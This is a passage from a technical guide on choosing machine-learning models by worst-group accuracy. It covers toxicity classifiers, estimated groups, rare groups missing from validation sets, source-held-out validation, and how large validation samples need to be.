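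### The case for looking at the worst group

Average and worst-group accuracy can differ greatly. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, trained classifiers on CivilComments, a public set of online comments labelled toxic or not. They measured accuracy in 16 overlapping groups, each defined by an identity the comment mentioned, such as Muslim or female, and by whether the comment was toxic.

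| Training method | Mean accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.891 | 0.022 |
| LV-Empirical | 0.899 | 0.185 |
| GroupDRO | 0.770 | 0.456 |
| LV-Group | 0.828 | 0.516 |

LV-Empirical adds extra weight on the largest individual losses, GroupDRO concentrates on the groups with the highest loss, and LV-Group does both. A developer choosing by mean accuracy would pick LV-Empirical, which misclassifies more than four in five comments in its worst group. LV-Group's mean accuracy is 7 points lower, but its worst-group accuracy is 33 points higher.

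The classifier trained in the ordinary way, on average loss, labelled 89% of all comments correctly but only 2% of those in its worst group. We would expect this from a classifier that labels nearly every comment harmless when toxic comments are uncommon. The groups depend partly on the true label, so worst-group accuracy suits choosing between yes-or-no classifiers like these. For probability forecasts, weighting cases by their outcome would reward exaggerated probabilities.

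Chen and colleagues had already used worst-group selection to set up LV-Empirical. They tried 21 values for the weight on the largest losses and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Worst-group accuracy on the test data was still only 0.185, because selection can only choose among the candidates, and none of them did well on the worst group. Most of the improvement in the table came from training methods that used the groups.

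Even an average that weights the groups equally may not reveal low accuracy in one of them. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) simulated four groups, two with 45% of the training data each and two with 5% each. TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, had an accuracy of about 66% averaged equally over the groups and about 31% in the worst group.

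### What to do without group labels

All four rules require the developer to know which group each validation case belongs to. The training data doesn't need these labels. *ProME*, for example, trains without them and uses the labelled validation cases twice. It first refits the last layer of each saved checkpoint on data balanced across the groups, then ranks the refitted models by worst-group accuracy. A checkpoint that looks poor before the refit can be the best afterwards, since it may have learned useful features that its original last layer used badly. Developers should therefore score the version of each model that people will use. But if the same labelled cases are used for both refitting and ranking, the winner's score is likely to be too high.

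If nobody has labelled the groups, a developer can try to estimate them. Kim and colleagues did this for training in three steps:

1. They passed each training case through the pretrained model and recorded its embedding, the list of numbers by which the model represents that case internally.
2. Within each class of the outcome, they clustered the cases with similar embeddings.
3. They treated each combination of class and cluster as a group.

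Training on these estimated groups raised average worst-group accuracy on five tabular datasets, so the clusters contained useful information. Kim and colleagues also describe methods that give extra weight to the cases an initial model got wrong. Doing this when selecting a model is risky because some of those cases have wrong labels, and giving them extra weight could favour a model that reproduces those labels.

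Estimated groups may also miss the division that matters, as clustering did on the bone X-rays described earlier. Labelling a sample of validation cases by hand is slower, but it lets the developer define the groups.

### When the worst group's score is mostly noise

Zhang and colleagues tested the choice of criterion directly in March 2026, using an artificial problem in which total loss and worst-group loss conflict. The groups were overlapping ranges of a single input, and the smallest group had target values unlike the rest. Correcting the predictions for a neighbouring group reduced the total loss but made predictions worse where that group overlapped with the smallest one. Tuning by total loss therefore tended to favour the correction, while tuning by worst-group loss tended to avoid it.

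They used four learning methods and repeated each test 20 times. With 26,000 training points, tuning for either worst-group loss or total loss lowered the chosen loss. For one method, Sleeping Expert, tuning for the worst group lowered that group's loss only slightly and raised total loss substantially.

With 260 training points, tuning for the worst group became unreliable. For Sleeping Expert, it produced a higher worst-group loss than tuning by total loss did. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the high variance of worst-group loss and the added randomness of Sleeping Expert. They recommend tuning for the target metric when there is enough validation data, and say total loss is often more reliable when there isn't. Because they designed the problem to create a conflict, it cannot show how often real groups conflict.

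The number of groups matters as well as their size. Suppose a model is exactly 80% accurate in each of 64 groups and the developer tests it on 20 cases from each. The lowest measured accuracy will average about 57% because of chance alone. Selecting among such models by their worst group would mostly reward luck in which cases were sampled.

A natural remedy is to average the scores of the M worst groups. With M = 1 this is worst-group selection, and with M = K it is the equal-weight rule. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) tried M = 3 on photographs of textures they had redrawn in different artistic styles. Each combination of a texture and a style was a group. In the training data, most examples of a texture had the same style, so models could learn to recognise the style instead of the texture. The dataset has an average of 120 original photographs per texture,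 a fifth of them for validation, so a typical group could have had at most about 24 validation images.

For each number of groups, Mussard and colleagues drew ten different selections of textures and styles and trained five times on each. They judged the final models by their accuracy on the worst group. With 16 or more groups, tuning by the average accuracy of the three worst groups led to higher worst-group accuracy than tuning by the worst group alone. With 64 groups, even tuning by plain accuracy did slightly better than tuning by the worst group.

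Another reason they give, besides noise, is that on difficult data the worst group's accuracy is often close to zero for every setting, so a search that learns from earlier scores has nothing to guide it. The published comparison used a training method that draws equally from every group, so the advantage might differ with other methods. The best value of M probably also depends on how many groups there are and how similar their results are.

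### When the validation set contains no rare cases

A rare group may not appear in the validation set at all. Larsson (2026), in *Feature Normalization under Finite Training Budgets*, simulated this with a model that had only two yes-or-no inputs. One was present in half of the cases and the other in 0.5%, and the rare input had a much larger effect on the outcome. Larsson compared leaving the inputs as they were with standardising them by dividing each by its standard deviation. Standardising makes each rare training case change the model more.

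Larsson made 4,096 runs. In each run, a selection procedure chose the learning rate and the stopping point by the loss on validation cases with the rare input. If the validation set had no such cases, the procedure used the loss over all validation cases.

| Validation cases | Runs with no rare validation case |
|---|---|
| 128 | 2,206 (54%) |
| 512 | 326 (8%) |
| 2,048 | 0 |

With 128 validation cases, the fallback made standardising the inputs come out worse than leaving them alone. Standardising gave an average loss on rare cases 1.133 higher over all runs, but 0.022 lower when Larsson fixed the settings beforehand using separate runs. The loss was 0.105 lower on average when the validation set contained a rare case, and 2.193 higher when it contained none.

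The fallback could barely detect mistakes about the rare input's effect, which would explain the reversal. In a case without that input, such a mistake adds about 40,000 times less to the squared error than it does in a case with it. Standardised training learns quickly from each rare case, including from its noise, so some of its candidates were probably far off, and the fallback could not reject them. Without standardising, the estimated effect stays close to its starting value of zero, which is wrong but never far off.

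A silent fallback when the rare group is missing is dangerous because the developer believes the choice depends on that group's results. The procedure would be safer if it stopped and reported the problem. If the group makes up a share s of the population, n random cases contain none of it with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. For a share of 0.5%, a developer needs about 600 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one from the group, and one case is far too few to compare models.

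Larsson also found that selection by a rare group can work well with only a few dozen cases. In a version where 2% of cases had the rare input, 2,048 validation cases contained about 41 of them on average. With settings fixed beforehand, the true loss on rare cases was 0.153 without standardising and 0.134 with it. Selecting by the loss on the rare validation cases reduced these figures to 0.039 and 0.026. The candidates differed so much that a noisy score was usually enough to distinguish good ones from bad, but selection still made the result worse in 18% of runs without standardising and 21% with it.

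### When people will use the model in new conditions

Selecting by groups may seem especially useful when a model will be used in conditions absent from the available data. A developer can simulate this by leaving out each data source in turn, training on the rest, and testing on the one left out. A candidate that does well on every omitted source might also do well on a new one.

Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested this idea on image classifiers. Each task had 64 candidate settings. The rule took the 16 with the best accuracy on validation images pooled from all the known sources. From those it selected the one with the highest

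mean accuracy − standard deviation

where both are calculated over the omitted sources. Subtracting the standard deviation favours even performance, which makes this a milder relative of worst-group selection. Zaveri developed the rule on two sets of images and fixed it before looking at results on two others.

On those two, the rule's accuracy on new sources was 0.097 percentage points higher than the accuracy from choosing the best pooled score. The 95% interval ran from −0.685 to +0.960, which is compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm. The rule was more accurate on five of the 14 new sources and less accurate on nine. Zaveri concludes that the result does not establish that the two approaches are equivalent or that validation by source fails in general.

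Whether this small average is a gain or a loss depends on how the results are weighted. One dataset had four new sources and an average gain of 0.444 points, and the other had ten and an average loss of 0.251. Zaveri gave the two datasets equal weight, which produced the gain of 0.097. Giving all 14 sources equal weight would produce a loss of about 0.05. Individual results ranged from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.3.

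In all 14 tasks, the selected candidate had a better score for even performance than the candidate with the best pooled accuracy, but it did better on the new source in only five. Differences among the known sources may be a poor guide to the next one. Leaving out a source also makes the training data less varied than the final model's. In 11 of the 14 tasks, the better of the two choices changed with the random seed used for final training, so some of the wins and losses were probably due to chance.

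An earlier rule in the same study gave half its weight to the average over omitted sources and half to the worst source. With the study's main search method, this rule lowered accuracy by 0.121 points on a set of images and by 0.344 points on product reviews. Only the loss on the reviews was clearly distinguishable from zero.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* found a similar limit without using groups for selection. It tuned every method on data from the original conditions. Improvements on that data predicted improvements under the same conditions and under moderate shifts. Under severe shifts, such as a new kind of engine fault, the rank correlation was 0.04, so the validation gains barely predicted which methods would improve.

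### Is the validation set large enough?

The standard error of a measured accuracy p on n independent cases is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a group of 50 cases and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/50) = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 69% to 91%, so a developer learns very little about whether the model meets an 80% standard in this group.

Chance can affect whether a model meets a minimum standard. If the rule requires at least 40 correct answers out of 50 (80%), a model with a true accuracy of 85% fails about 12% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 75% passes about 26% of the time. With many candidates, at least one substandard model is more likely to pass by luck.

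Comparing two candidates on the same cases is somewhat easier, because only the cases where exactly one of them is right affect the difference. Suppose candidate P gets 38 of the 50 right and candidate Q gets 42. Q alone is right in six cases and P alone in two. If b and c are these two counts, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

which is √(8 − 16/50)/50 = 0.055. Q leads by 8 points with a standard error of 5.5. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as six to two would happen 29% of the time. On separate samples of 50 the standard error would be larger still, at 8.0 points.

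If the models continued to differ on 16% of cases, a lead of 8 points would be twice its standard error with about 100 cases, and a lead of 4 points with about 400. For a group that makes up 2% of the population, a random validation set would need about 5,000 cases to include 100 from the group, and about 20,000 to include 400. It is usually cheaper to collect extra cases from the group and correct for the oversampling when calculating the overall average.

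These formulas describe ordinary sampling error for one comparison. A guarantee that covers every candidate and every group at once needs far more data. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound that Zhang and colleagues use is at least 9√(5.08/n) at 95% confidence. With 50 cases this is 2.9, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 41,000 cases in the group. Larsson's results with 41 rare cases suggest that such bounds are very cautious.

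A more practical check is to resample the validation cases within each group many times, with replacement, and apply the selection rule each time. If the same candidate usually wins, there is probably enough data for that choice. If the winner keeps changing, the developer can still use the group scores to rule out candidates that fail badly, then choose among the rest by a steadier average.
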